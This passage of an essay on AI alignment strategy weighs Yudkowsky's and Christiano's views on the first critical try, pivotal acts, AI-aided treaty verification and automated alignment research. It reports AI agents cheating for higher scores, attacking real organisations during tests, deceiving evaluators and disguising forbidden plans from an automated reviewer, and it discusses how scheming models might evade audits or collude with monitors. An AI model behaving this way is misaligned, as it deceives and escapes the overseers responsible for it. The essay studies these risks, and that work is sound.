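Developers have to train a system while it is too weak to be a threat, or in situations where it can't do much harm, because they can't let a dangerous system do lethal things and correct it afterwards. The good behaviour must carry over to a far more capable system with options it never had in training, including overpowering the people in charge. This is Karnofsky's King Lear problem in its most dangerous form. Developers can simulate the opportunity to take over, but Yudkowsky expects that training on the simulation would produce a superficial patch that fails in a much more intelligent system.

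He also thinks that many problems appear only at high levels of capability, or return at those levels after an earlier fix. Developers could try to produce these problems on purpose in weaker systems, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, succeed in producing them early, and find solutions that still hold later. If capability rises quickly, many of the things that kept the system safe may fail at about the same time. His example is human evolution, in which natural selection shaped people to leave descendants. Their behaviour served that end fairly well for tens of thousands of years, but then, within a very short time by evolutionary standards, they invented contraception.

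At some point developers run a system that would kill everyone if it were misaligned. Yudkowsky calls this the first critical try. He accepts that people can learn many things from weaker systems beforehand, and he thinks they would solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited attempts. But he argues that no one would survive a failure on the critical try to learn from it.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that developers must indeed succeed on the first critical try. But he thought Yudkowsky tended to move from this to the much stronger claim that earlier experiments and failures can't teach them what they need. Christiano expected researchers to learn a great deal by ordinary trial and error. He worried more that nothing forces a developer to solve the problem before it builds a more powerful system. On this view,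 much of the difficulty lies in how institutions behave rather than in the science.

The reply is stronger if progress is gradual. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that capability won't jump far ahead of the computing power and research effort behind it. Each system would then be only somewhat more capable than the last, and a lethal tendency would probably have shown up in a milder form a generation or two earlier. The reply is stronger still if titotal is right that early rogue systems would lose.

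Much depends on whether an AI system's options grow as gradually as its skill. A burglar who gets slightly better at picking locks each month still goes from no access to the vault to full access in one night. Yudkowsky's argument relies on something like this being true of AI. Christiano can accept it and still hope that years of observing AI with more limited options would reveal a good deal about it.

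### What the 2026 record can decide

If gradual progress reveals failures in time, we would expect dangerous tendencies to appear first in incidents that people survive, developers to find the causes, and their remedies to work on later models. The first has happened, and OpenAI found plausible causes within weeks. The remedy worked completely on OpenAI's own test, but AISI's September result is evidence against the third expectation, at least for the remedies tried so far.

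Yudkowsky's view also predicts survivable failures, since nothing in 2026 was powerful enough to be a critical try. It further predicts that new kinds of misbehaviour emerge as capability rises, that people fail to anticipate them, and that early fixes don't carry over. AISI did write that it hadn't anticipated the extent and severity of the deception it saw. But the main cause of the Hugging Face attack was cheating for a better score, which researchers had seen in simple game-playing programs a decade earlier. They had foreseen the problem and still hadn't fixed it. That fits neither side especially well. It fits Christiano's worry about institutions rather better, as do the six weeks that passed between when OpenAI first saw the message board and the attack.

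Yudkowsky argues that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Astra's greater control over its written reasoning doesn't clearly support this argument, because OpenAI doesn't attribute the change to such training, and a more capable model might gain that control anyway.

So the record shifts the odds very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year like 2026 had a 90 percent chance of happening if Yudkowsky is right and an 80 percent chance if the gradual view is right. Someone who began the year giving each view a 50 percent chance should end it giving Yudkowsky's view 53 percent.

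A better test would check whether remedies for one kind of failure prevent other kinds in more capable models. Outsiders could write the new tests and keep them secret until the developer had finished training, and developers could run them long before any system was powerful enough to be lethal. Investigators would need far more access than they had in July. The Decoder reported that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data, and ideally to remove parts of that data and see how the behaviour changes. The case for gradual learning would be much stronger if remedies regularly carried over from one generation to the next, and hard to defend if they regularly did not.

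Even good results would not cover the situation that worries Yudkowsky most, in which a model has a real opportunity to take control from humanity. No test in 2026 gave a model that opportunity, and no developer could responsibly run such a test. Developers can draw on evidence from systems such as Astra if their strategy limits AI to work whose mistakes people can repair. But if a strategy gives one system enough power to stop every other AI project, its developer has to rely on theory for the most dangerous part.

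## Could one limited task by an early AGI end the danger?

In a pivotal act, people would use an early AGI to end the acute risk period with a single large action. The hope is that the AGI would only have to do this one job, without running the world or understanding everything people value, and that humanity would then have time to work out the rest.

### What counts as a pivotal act

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, defines the term more broadly, as any action that will make a large positive difference a billion years from now. The standard is high because people can connect almost any useful project to human survival by some chain of reasoning. Someone who wants to study how driverless cars affect jobs could argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to start an AI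 arms race. Arbital rejects such arguments because unemployment would be only one of many influences on the outcome.

The entry compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red ones good and black ones catastrophic. Dealing continues until an ace appears or some other card stops the game. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent would be very welcome but not pivotal.

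By this standard a very safe AI can be useless. An AI that can output only machine-checkable proofs of theorems its owners chose in advance isn't pivotal, because nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would save the world. Arbital does count an AI as pivotal if it scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. In one month, each of them would have more than 800 years to work on alignment. They might still fail, so this would not by itself end the acute risk period, but they would have far better prospects than researchers in a race. Some people use the term even more loosely, for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades, and *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* objects to this.

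### An AGI that does one job and stops

A task-directed AGI is the natural system for a pivotal act. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes it as one that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort and resources. If its owner tells it to paint one car pink, it paints the car and stops. A system built to keep raising its car-painting score would have a reason to continue and to gather more resources. The main alternative is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a Sovereign, an AGI that pursues long-term goals in the world on its own judgement.

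A task-directed AGI may be easier to align, partly because it can ask its users questions before and during the task, and its developers can try to limit its abilities to what the task requires. Explaining to an AI how to cure cancer without killing patients or doing other harm would be hard, but probably easier than giving it a full account of right and wrong. Even so, Arbital claims only that the problem might go from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

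In the discussion below the entry, Christiano doubted that restricting an AI to human orders makes it much safer. He imagined a system that usually predicts what its user would order and only occasionally asks. He thought its mistakes would mostly be harmless, since even a crude model of people can predict that the user won't order his own death. A system that needs a human for every longer-term decision would be far slower. The humans would also need advice from other AI systems, which would need humans for their own decisions, so the human work could grow exponentially.

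Yudkowsky thought it more than 50 percent likely that a Sovereign would be a lot harder to build than an AGI for limited tasks. He wanted an AI that avoids unnecessary side effects and reports the large ones it expects, so people can check them. Such an AI could make a burrito without predicting what humans would think about the long-term social effects of AI burrito-making. Christiano's point about speed matters a lot to a developer with a short lead, but less if the AGI has to do only one job.

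The minimal aligned AGI in MIRI's 2017 chain takes the restriction further by leaving out every capability that isn't needed to end the acute risk period. Bensinger explained in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* that "minimal" refers to the system's capabilities, not to the work on its safety. Limiting the capabilities makes the system easier to control, but it still needs other safeguards.

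The *Minimality principle* recommends that developers choose the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AGI, even if another plan looks less risky. Suppose one plan has the AGI design an alarming machine, while another has it write polite letters that persuade every government to ban AGI. The letters may be the more dangerous plan, although they look safer, because the AGI must understand people well enough to change their minds and could use the same skill on its operators. Designing the machine may require it to understand only physics and materials.

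Developers might apply the same principle inside the system by letting an AGI look for solutions within one field most of the time and requiring their permission before it searches for strategies across every field it knows.

### Yudkowsky's argument

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that even the least dangerous pivotal act would need a very dangerous system. His argument has seven steps:

1. If the leading developers refrain from building AGI, they only delay the danger. Chips are everywhere and methods keep improving, so weaker and weaker groups become able to build it.
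2. A system too weak to be dangerous does nothing to stop those groups.
3. While only one or a few groups have AGI, one of them must therefore use it to prevent everyone else from building an unaligned AGI.
4. No use of AI is both weak enough to be harmless and powerful enough to achieve this. Since people can't stop all the other developers today, the AI would have to do things they could not have worked out for themselves.
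5. The system must therefore be able to kill everyone, and its safety must come from a design that successfully prevents it from doing so. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear core that melts down if its operators don't maintain the right conditions.
6. Developers can't let the system practise the real task. A million failed attempts would cost too much, and other people would notice the first few. Its skill and its good behaviour must both carry over from cheaper and safer exercises.
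7. People can't check the plan before using it, because the plan will depend on things the AGI knows and they don't.

If all seven steps are right, developers have to align a system that could kill everyone, without having seen it do the job and without fully understanding its plan. Yudkowsky doesn't think they are on course to do this.

Yudkowsky's usual example of the power required is "burn all GPUs", the chips on which developers train most AI. The AGI would build tiny machines that hunted the chips down worldwide. He says he doesn't advocate this, and that it would be needlessly hard to align because the machines would have to work in a very complicated environment. He calls it a mild overestimate of the power an AGI would need to stop others from destroying the world within six months or three years. He chose an example he could disown because he expects every real candidate to remain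 outside the range of policies people are willing to discuss. He also uses it as a quick test of alignment proposals, asking how they could be used to align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world.

### Would refraining only delay the danger?

Yudkowsky guesses that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. An agreement among the powerful would postpone this, but he thinks only a complete worldwide halt to progress in chips and software would prevent it. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he says he once wrote fiction about a world that stopped its computing industry and made powerful computers only at one hidden base. He didn't believe Earth would do the same.

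Christiano partly agrees. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he calls "don't build powerful AI" a difficult policy problem that needs a kind of international cooperation that has often failed even when the stakes were obvious. But he gives it a much higher chance of success than Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving. A plan with a 5 percent chance of success, though poor by ordinary standards, is the best one available to somebody who gives the alternatives 1 percent. MIRI itself now campaigns for a halt.

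The length of the delay also matters. In the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, a review of Yudkowsky's essay by a writer who posts as lc, one of Yudkowsky's defenders read the first step narrowly, to mean that powerful countries can delay AGI, and a treaty would help enormously, but eventually someone in a small country with enough chips will build it. That is hard to deny, but it doesn't follow that an AGI must end the danger, because researchers could use the delay to solve alignment. Yudkowsky thinks people could do so with a hundred years and unlimited attempts. So the first step supports his conclusion only if any realistic delay would be too short to solve alignment.

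### Does it have to be one act?

Christiano calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He thinks aligned AI could reduce the danger through three contributions, none of which has to be decisive: advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and using up the "free energy" on which an unaligned AI might grow explosively. Free energy here means opportunities that nobody has yet taken, such as easy profits or badly protected computers.

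Suppose, for illustration, that rivals create a 40 percent risk of catastrophe each year, and that ten separate measures each remove a fifth of whatever risk remains. The annual risk falls to about 4 percent, and the chance of catastrophe over ten years falls from over 99 percent to about 35 percent. This large reduction supports Christiano's claim that no particular act needs to be pivotal, but a 35 percent chance is still terrible, so the measures would have to keep getting better. Yudkowsky would also reject the assumption that modest measures remove a fifth of the risk. His example of a modest measure is GPT-4 posting scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, which he thinks would do nothing to stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

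In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch suggests that many people and institutions could bring about a decisive change through many separate acts instead of a single pivotal act. This takes more coordination, but he thinks it may be more feasible and involve less extreme risks.

Critch had argued in an earlier post that merely intending to carry out a pivotal act does harm. This is plausible because a company that plans to disable every other AI project gives its rivals a reason to hurry and governments a reason to seize it before it is ready. The company could keep the plan secret, but then nobody could trust its promises in negotiations about slowing down. All this can happen even if the company never builds an AGI capable of the act.

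The small leads of 2026 favour Critch's argument. A company seven weeks ahead has very little time to align an AGI and use it to stop everyone else, whereas a shared process can include the companies close behind. But somebody always remains outside a shared process, and the participants must finish before that outsider catches up.

### Is there really no weak pivotal act?

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Yudkowsky's evidence is partly that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and found none, and partly that stopping every AGI project on Earth obviously takes a lot of power. But people may be unable to do something today because they don't know how, or because they know how but lack the labour. Yudkowsky's reasoning applies much better to a lack of knowledge than to a lack of labour. Ten thousand copies of an AI with the skills of an ordinary programmer could do work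 that no government can currently staff, without any copy having an idea its supervisors couldn't follow.

Christiano broadly expects developers to train early powerful AI on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine these skills in large projects, at first with many humans involved. He thinks Yudkowsky ignores this possibility in arguing that AI can't safely practise for a pivotal act. A commenter on the 2026 review answered that Christiano's view assumes people will stay closely involved. Companies in a race may not keep them involved once the AI is much more effective than the humans working with it.

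Christiano also expects that by the time an AI could overpower humanity with tiny machines, other AI systems would already have killed everyone in a more boring way or made human research far more advanced. If he is right, it's a mistake to measure the power needed for a pivotal act against today's world. The act wouldn't necessarily be easier, though, because rivals would have better technology too.

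Much depends on whether developers can give an AI the skills for one job without giving it the skills to take over. Yudkowsky says they can't, just as nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. In *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, lc replied that this had proved wrong in the way that matters. AI companies spend billions of dollars training models for specific kinds of work, and a model trained on software improves at software much faster than at anything else. The companies aren't training models to manipulate people or seize power, so lc hoped those skills might lag behind.

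Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed. He granted that one can train a narrow system to play chess, but argued that in more useful work, special training raises a model only slightly above its general level, and that new generations of models that get better at programming also get better at law. He added that programming and AI research are among the skills a cautious developer would most like to withhold. Another participant sided more with lc, because the training behind OpenAI's models o1 and o3 had carried over to other tasks less than he had thought possible. But he doubted that companies could train models for alignment research as easily as for software, which has plenty of data and results that a computer can partly check.

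Nobody in this exchange had figures. As lc suggested, AI companies have probably measured how much of the gain from software training carries over to other skills, and those measurements would help settle the matter. Until someone publishes them, Yudkowsky's claim that there is no weak pivotal act is a reasonable guess from a failed search, not a proof that one is impossible.

Some critics agree that the first AGI should be as limited as possible but disagree with MIRI about how limited it can be. They would build the least dangerous AGI that developers can meaningfully align, even if it can't stop anyone else, and use what they learn to build a stronger one later. Requiring the AGI to be able to change the world as well would make it more dangerous. It might not shut down after completing its task. If the task only partly succeeded, angry rivals would start again, and the developers would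 be tempted to use the AGI against them a second time.

Yudkowsky replies that the critics' weaker AGI may be safe, but so is a sponge, and neither does anything about the developer who catches up in six months. This is a good reply if a reckless rival is six months behind. If an agreement has gained the developers ten years, the weaker AGI looks like the better first step, because they have time to learn from it.

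### Could people check the plan first?

Yudkowsky thinks a developer can't safely use a dangerous system for a pivotal act by having it only propose a plan, which people would study before carrying it out. He argues that if people can foresee all the effects of a plan, the AI that made it is much weaker than they are in that field.

Christiano considers this probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He says that checking a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every field of research and development. For example, thousands of mathematicians can follow a proof that none of them could have discovered.

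Still, checking that a design does nothing beyond its intended task can be harder than checking that it works. Engineers can test in a few minutes whether a program sorts a list correctly, but miss a deliberate back door in it for years. One commenter on *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, though more sceptical of Yudkowsky on this question than on others, argued similarly that in the GPU example, people might need months or years to understand the machines well enough to know that they would attack only GPUs, and not humans or the AGI's off-switch.

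So Christiano's reply is most convincing when the AI produces research, which people can test in small pieces and discard if it fails. It is less convincing for a single enormous action that nobody can undo. Even if people could check the plan for such an action, they might not have time, for example if checking takes a year and a rival developer is only six months behind.

### AI that helps to verify a treaty

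Arbital lists a world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies as a borderline case. A related but more modest plan would be a treaty between several states that don't trust each other, banning large training runs and using AI to help check compliance. Whether developers can align the AI this plan needs depends on which jobs it does.

| Job for the AI | Skill it needs | Can people check its work? | Does it pass? |
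|---|---|---|---|
| Search satellite pictures, power use and chip sales for hidden data centres | Known methods on a very large scale | Yes for the sites it reports, partly for those it misses | Yes |
| Read the records of declared data centres for signs of banned training | A competent engineer's | Mostly, if each state uses its own AI and compares results | Probably |
| Design devices that report what chips are doing | Expert engineering or better | Partly, since a design can hide a flaw | Uncertain |
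| Break into foreign networks to find secret projects | Skilled hacking at great speed | No, it acts before people can follow | No |

The search for hidden data centres passes because most of the AI's mistakes would do little harm. If it wrongly reports a data centre, an inspector wastes a day. The serious risk is that a scheming AI leaves a real site off its list, because inspectors won't visit a site they haven't been told about. States could test for this by including data from known sites to see whether the AI reports them, and by using several unrelated models. Yudkowsky expects superintelligent systems to make deals with the systems that are supposed to check them, but the mechanism he describes requires more than human-level intelligence.

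Hacking is not a workable choice for the limited task, given the evidence from July 2026. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real organisations and people during tests that were meant to stay within limits. A state that used such agents against foreign military networks would be relying on them to obey the kind of limits they had already broken in tests, and might start a war.

Whether the safe jobs would add up to a pivotal act depends on why there is no treaty yet. If verification is the only obstacle, a fairly weak AI that solved it would be enough to get a treaty signed, and would come close to the weak pivotal act that Yudkowsky says doesn't exist. If states refuse because they want AGI for themselves, better inspection won't help. An AI would then have to persuade or force them to sign, and both require dangerous capabilities.

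The treaty must also last long enough. If, to use invented figures, a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips today, inspectors can reliably find any site with more than 10,000, and better methods halve the number needed every year, a dangerous project could escape notice after a little more than three years. This is the same problem as in Yudkowsky's first step. AI-assisted verification can pass the capability test and still only delay the danger, unless the treaty also limits research on methods or the inspectors improve just as quickly.

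### Who may act for everyone?

Even if a pivotal act would work and a company had an AGI able to carry it out, the company would be making a decision for about eight billion people without their authorization.

Christiano points out that anyone powerful enough to take away the world's advanced chips could also dictate a new world order. Existing states would correctly see that power as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how hard a secret takeover would be and how forcefully governments would respond. A sufficiently capable AGI might overcome these practical difficulties, but the objection would remain that nobody had chosen its owners to rule.

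A defender of the act can answer that every AGI developer already puts the whole world at risk without asking. A company that could prevent extinction and chose not to would also be deciding for everyone. If people were almost certain to die otherwise, very few would object afterwards to being saved without permission.

That defence relies on an estimate of the danger that most people don't share. An act that has a 40 percent chance of killing a billion people, but otherwise removes all risk from AI, is within the limit Yudkowsky says he would accept. The expected number of deaths from it is 400 million. For someone who thinks there is a 95 percent chance that all eight billion people will otherwise die, the expected toll without the act is 7.6 billion, so the act is worth the risk. Someone who puts the probability at 5 percent expects 400 million deaths either way, and sees a company risking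 a billion lives for no expected benefit. The company would be imposing its own estimate of the danger on everyone else, when even AI safety researchers disagree widely about it.

The temptation also continues after the act, because users can always give a task-directed AGI another order. Arbital notes that they face this temptation for as long as they have the AGI, whereas the makers of a Sovereign face it mainly while building it. Restricting the AGI to tasks may make it easier to align, but it also makes the outcome depend more on the character of its owners, which is one reason Yudkowsky demanded that the people in command be so trustworthy. Owners without public support would also face more resistance, and they would look more like a dictatorship each time they used the AGI to suppress that resistance.

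They could avoid much of this by first getting authority from governments, ideally many. But a group with that authority could send inspectors and police to shut down dangerous AI projects, so it would need a far less powerful AGI, or perhaps none.

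## Could early AI systems align their successors?

A developer could use an early AGI for alignment research, a less dramatic job than stopping every rival. Human researchers would first align a system about as capable as they are. Many copies of that system would then work out how to align more capable ones.

The idea appeals to companies partly because human researchers are scarce. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* cites an estimate that about 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and says the number had grown sixfold by 2025. The leading companies already use AI to help build more capable AI. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that the companies fear humanity will be "left in the dust" if safety research doesn't speed up too.

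### From OpenAI's 2022 plan to Superalignment

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) set the goal of building an AI system aligned well enough to help solve all the other alignment problems. The plan relied on the claim that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it. If so, people could gradually shift from doing the research themselves to reviewing what AI produced.

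In 2023 OpenAI started a project called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI would then use vast amounts of computing power to have it work on aligning superintelligence. Leike and Sutskever reasoned that existing methods depend on people supervising AI, and that people can't reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. The project therefore needed a way to train AI on tasks that people find hard to judge, a way to check the resulting model, and a stress test of the whole process.

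The Superalignment team later collapsed, but the idea survived. Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic. According to Transformer, he doesn't think the field is ready to align systems smarter than people. He hopes it can manage the "much easier" task of building a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they trust to do it more than they trust themselves.

### One generation aligns the next

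Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a typical version of the strategy before criticising it. All four work at AISI. Their version goes roughly as follows:

1. Developers build AI agents that can do experimental alignment research, such as writing code and designing tests, and confirm that the agents aren't scheming.
2. Many copies of these agents work with human researchers on methods for aligning a slightly more capable successor.
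3. The agents and the researchers combine their evidence into an estimate of how likely the successor is to be scheming. They may present it as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.
4. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy the successor, which then joins the research on the generation after it.
5. AI does more of the work in each round. People at first choose the questions and judge the evidence, but later they act more like a funding body that reviews other people's results.
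6. Once AI outperforms people at every relevant part of alignment research, they hand over the main responsibility for it. This is the handoff.

The strategy depends on making each system only slightly more capable than the last, so that the earlier system may be able to align the later one. But errors can accumulate over many steps. Ten assessments that each have an independent 95 percent chance of being right will all be right only about 60 percent of the time. The real figure could be higher, because a trustworthy system might improve every later assessment, or lower, because a scheming system that passed the first assessment would help to write the next nine.

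A company can begin this strategy without anyone's permission, which makes it easier to start than a pivotal act or a treaty. But aligning successors does not by itself address rivals, so the company still needs a plan for them.

The handoff covers research and oversight, and people could in principle keep control of everything else. In *AI #197*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz opposes the much larger step of giving the future over to AI, but expects strong pressure to take it once superintelligence exists. A handoff would probably add to that pressure, because people who can no longer follow the research would have to trust AI's judgment about which systems are safe to build.

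### Bumpers for the first system

The first automated researcher matters most, since all the later work builds on it. Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* argues that a deep theory of alignment is unlikely to arrive in time, and proposes a way to align this researcher without one. Developers would use many methods of detecting misalignment at once. The essay compares these methods to the bumpers along a bowling lane, which keep a child's first throws out of the gutter, so that even a bad one will probably hit some pins.

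Developers start with a model that has learned from a large body of data and train it further to be helpful, harmless and honest. They audit it several times along the way, for instance by examining its internal workings or trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit finds a warning sign, they look for the cause in the training records and in earlier versions of the model. Then they go back to a point before the problem arose and change the training, repeating this until the audits find nothing wrong. They keep watching for warning signs after release. If their attempts keep failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why alignment seems unachievable.

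Anthropic had already done this on a small scale. Partly trained versions of its model Claude 3.7 cheated on coding tasks, and Anthropic adjusted the training, which reduced the cheating but didn't eliminate it.

The proposal assumes that the process will probably end after fairly few rounds, and that a model that passes all the audits is very likely to be aligned. Anthropic doesn't trust any single audit method, but it thinks half a dozen good ones would catch any early AGI misaligned enough to cause a catastrophe. To pass them all, such a model would have to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning and the parts of its internal workings that people can read, and distinguish real opportunities to do harm from many fake ones.

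If developers keep training and testing models until one passes, however, a model that passes after many failures deserves more suspicion than one that passes early. Suppose, for illustration, that the audits pass every aligned model and miss one misaligned model in 50. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, a model that passes has a 2 percent chance of being misaligned. If only one attempt in 20 does, that chance rises to 28 percent, even though the audits are just as accurate. Developers don't know which case they are in, but a long series of failures is evidence for the second, where they would need more than 14 attempts on average to get a pass, compared with two in the first.

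This calculation leaves out the further risk that developers who adjust the training after each failed audit will end up selecting a model that evades the audits. Anthropic thinks a full set of excellent bumpers might survive thousands of rounds of adjustment, while two or three bumpers could fail within a handful.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations missed severe misalignment in a partly trained model that showed a strong tendency to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic can reasonably say that this is why it wants several bumpers. But the test that exposed the misalignment imitated an attack that had already happened, and a developer might not have thought of such a test a few months earlier.

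Bumpers are meant for systems at about the level of human experts. Anthropic expects the approach to start failing once systems reason much better than people, because such systems may find ways past the audits that no human tester could have imagined. It hopes that automated researchers will have found better methods by then. Developers can also monitor and contain the automated researchers, which would limit the damage if the audits missed something.

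### How much research fits into a lead?

The speed of automated research depends heavily on the parts that AI can't speed up. Suppose a project would take people 100 days, and AI does 70 percent of the work 20 times faster. The other 30 percent, perhaps long training runs and human review, takes as long as before. The project now takes 30 + 70 ÷ 20 = 33.5 days, which is about three times faster. At that rate, a six-month lead allows about as much research as people would do in 18 months.

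A faster AI would add little. Even if it did its 70 percent of the work instantly, the other 30 days would remain, and the whole project would run only 3.3 times faster. Reducing the slow part from 30 to 10 percent of the work would make the project about seven times faster. This gives a developer in a hurry a strong reason to cut human review, which is also the developer's main protection against bad research.

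Eighteen months would cover the year of alignment work that Yudkowsky considers the minimum. But a typical recent model has a seven-week lead, which would yield less than five months of research at three times the normal speed.

### Can AI already do alignment research?

AI can do some of the work of aligning models very well when a computer can score the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known faults in small open-weight models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Two of the three researchers have ties to Anthropic, and the agents ran on its model Claude Opus 4.8.

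For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the existing research, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five tests, and the agents shared their findings before trying again. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it significantly damaged the model's other abilities.

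Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, depending on the fault. These methods also improved the models' scores on a test the agents had never seen and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents worked towards only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

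Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten faults. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150.

The comparison is biased towards the agents, as the researchers say. The people submitted one idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The scoring was also harsh, because a method got zero if even one test result failed to improve. On three of the seven faults, no human idea passed the ability check with a score above zero, which a second try might have changed. It is more telling that agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction. For faults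 like these, people seem to contribute most by deciding what to measure.

In another experiment, the same researchers tested the strategy itself on a small scale by using a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which scores 158. This version had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. With Sonnet's best solution, which used only about 2,400 examples, it reached 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8 reached 72 percent after the full training.

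These numbers are close, but Sonnet had spent the 60 hours improving its score on that same audit, so the score probably overstates how good its solution is. The early version had also received some alignment training already. The experiment shows that AI can do a large part of today's routine alignment work on a slightly stronger model, but it can't show whether this would work for faults that nobody has built a test for.

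Agents did much worse on questions without a score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the research questions of two unpublished papers, which the agents could not look up. The papers' authors graded the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect that a model for analysing tables is receiving data unlike the data it was built for. The agents, again running on Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of credit for each question, plus computing power for experiments.

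The authors gave the two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors'. But they abandoned good ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. In the other run, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". The agents' automated reviews never recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

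Two papers are a small sample. The authors also knew that AI had written what they were grading, and they may have preferred their own approach. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the result may already be out of date.

Research taste, the ability to judge which problems and methods are worth pursuing, seems to be part of the difficulty. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with what human researchers in four areas went on to study. The agents fell well short, more in turning directions into concrete approaches than in finding the right directions. But this test penalises any departure from what people do, so an AI with better taste than the human researchers would also score badly.

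Anthropic's TASTE test, which measures judgement about AI safety research, has a similar problem. Zvi writes in *AI #195* that newer models do worse on it than older ones once a shortcut is removed, and that some score below chance. A model that guessed at random would score at about chance, so a lower score means that the model systematically disagrees with the answer key. Zvi suggests that the models may have a different philosophy of research, but people who planned to hand alignment research to such a model would want to know whether the model or the answer key was right.

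### The companies' own measures

The leading developers also publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Zvi also cites the 26 percent figure in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures, and people still supervised the work.

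The same month, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

In November, Zvi's *AI #193* quoted the amended prospectus for Anthropic's share offering, which warned that the company "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. A company has legal reasons to be careful about what it puts in a prospectus, but it also has reasons to list every conceivable risk.

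All these figures are self-reported, and outsiders can't easily check what counts as leading a task. They also cover AI development as a whole, so a company could automate a quarter of its research but almost none of the alignment research that the strategy needs.

### Would the researcher already be dangerous?

An AI that is good at alignment research understands how developers train models, test them and catch them misbehaving, which is the knowledge a scheming AI would need to escape detection. The strategy also calls for many copies working at high speed on the company's most sensitive systems. Even if one human-level system couldn't overpower its developers, thousands in that position might do a lot of damage. Habryka's remark that AI research is among the skills a cautious developer would most like to withhold applies fully here.

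Leike answers that the first automated researcher needs to be only about as good as people, and that aligning it should be much easier than aligning a superintelligence. The 2026 experiments give this some support, because Opus 4.8 did useful alignment research while being far from able to take over the world. But it succeeded only on problems with clear scores, and nobody knows how capable a system must be to do the rest of alignment research. If systems gain good research judgement only when they also gain strategic skill, the objection will be much stronger for that work.

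Current automated researchers also need watching. Chen and colleagues examined 1,601 of their agents' attempts and found cheating in 39 (2.4 percent). In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer that had to approve it. Only the repeated submissions ever worked. The researchers don't think these agents were trying hard to avoid being caught, so the low rate offers little reassurance about a system that does try hard.

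### Research that looks right and isn't

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the strategy could fail even if none of the AI systems is scheming. Developers might deploy an unsafe successor because a convincing but mistaken body of research indicated that it was safe.

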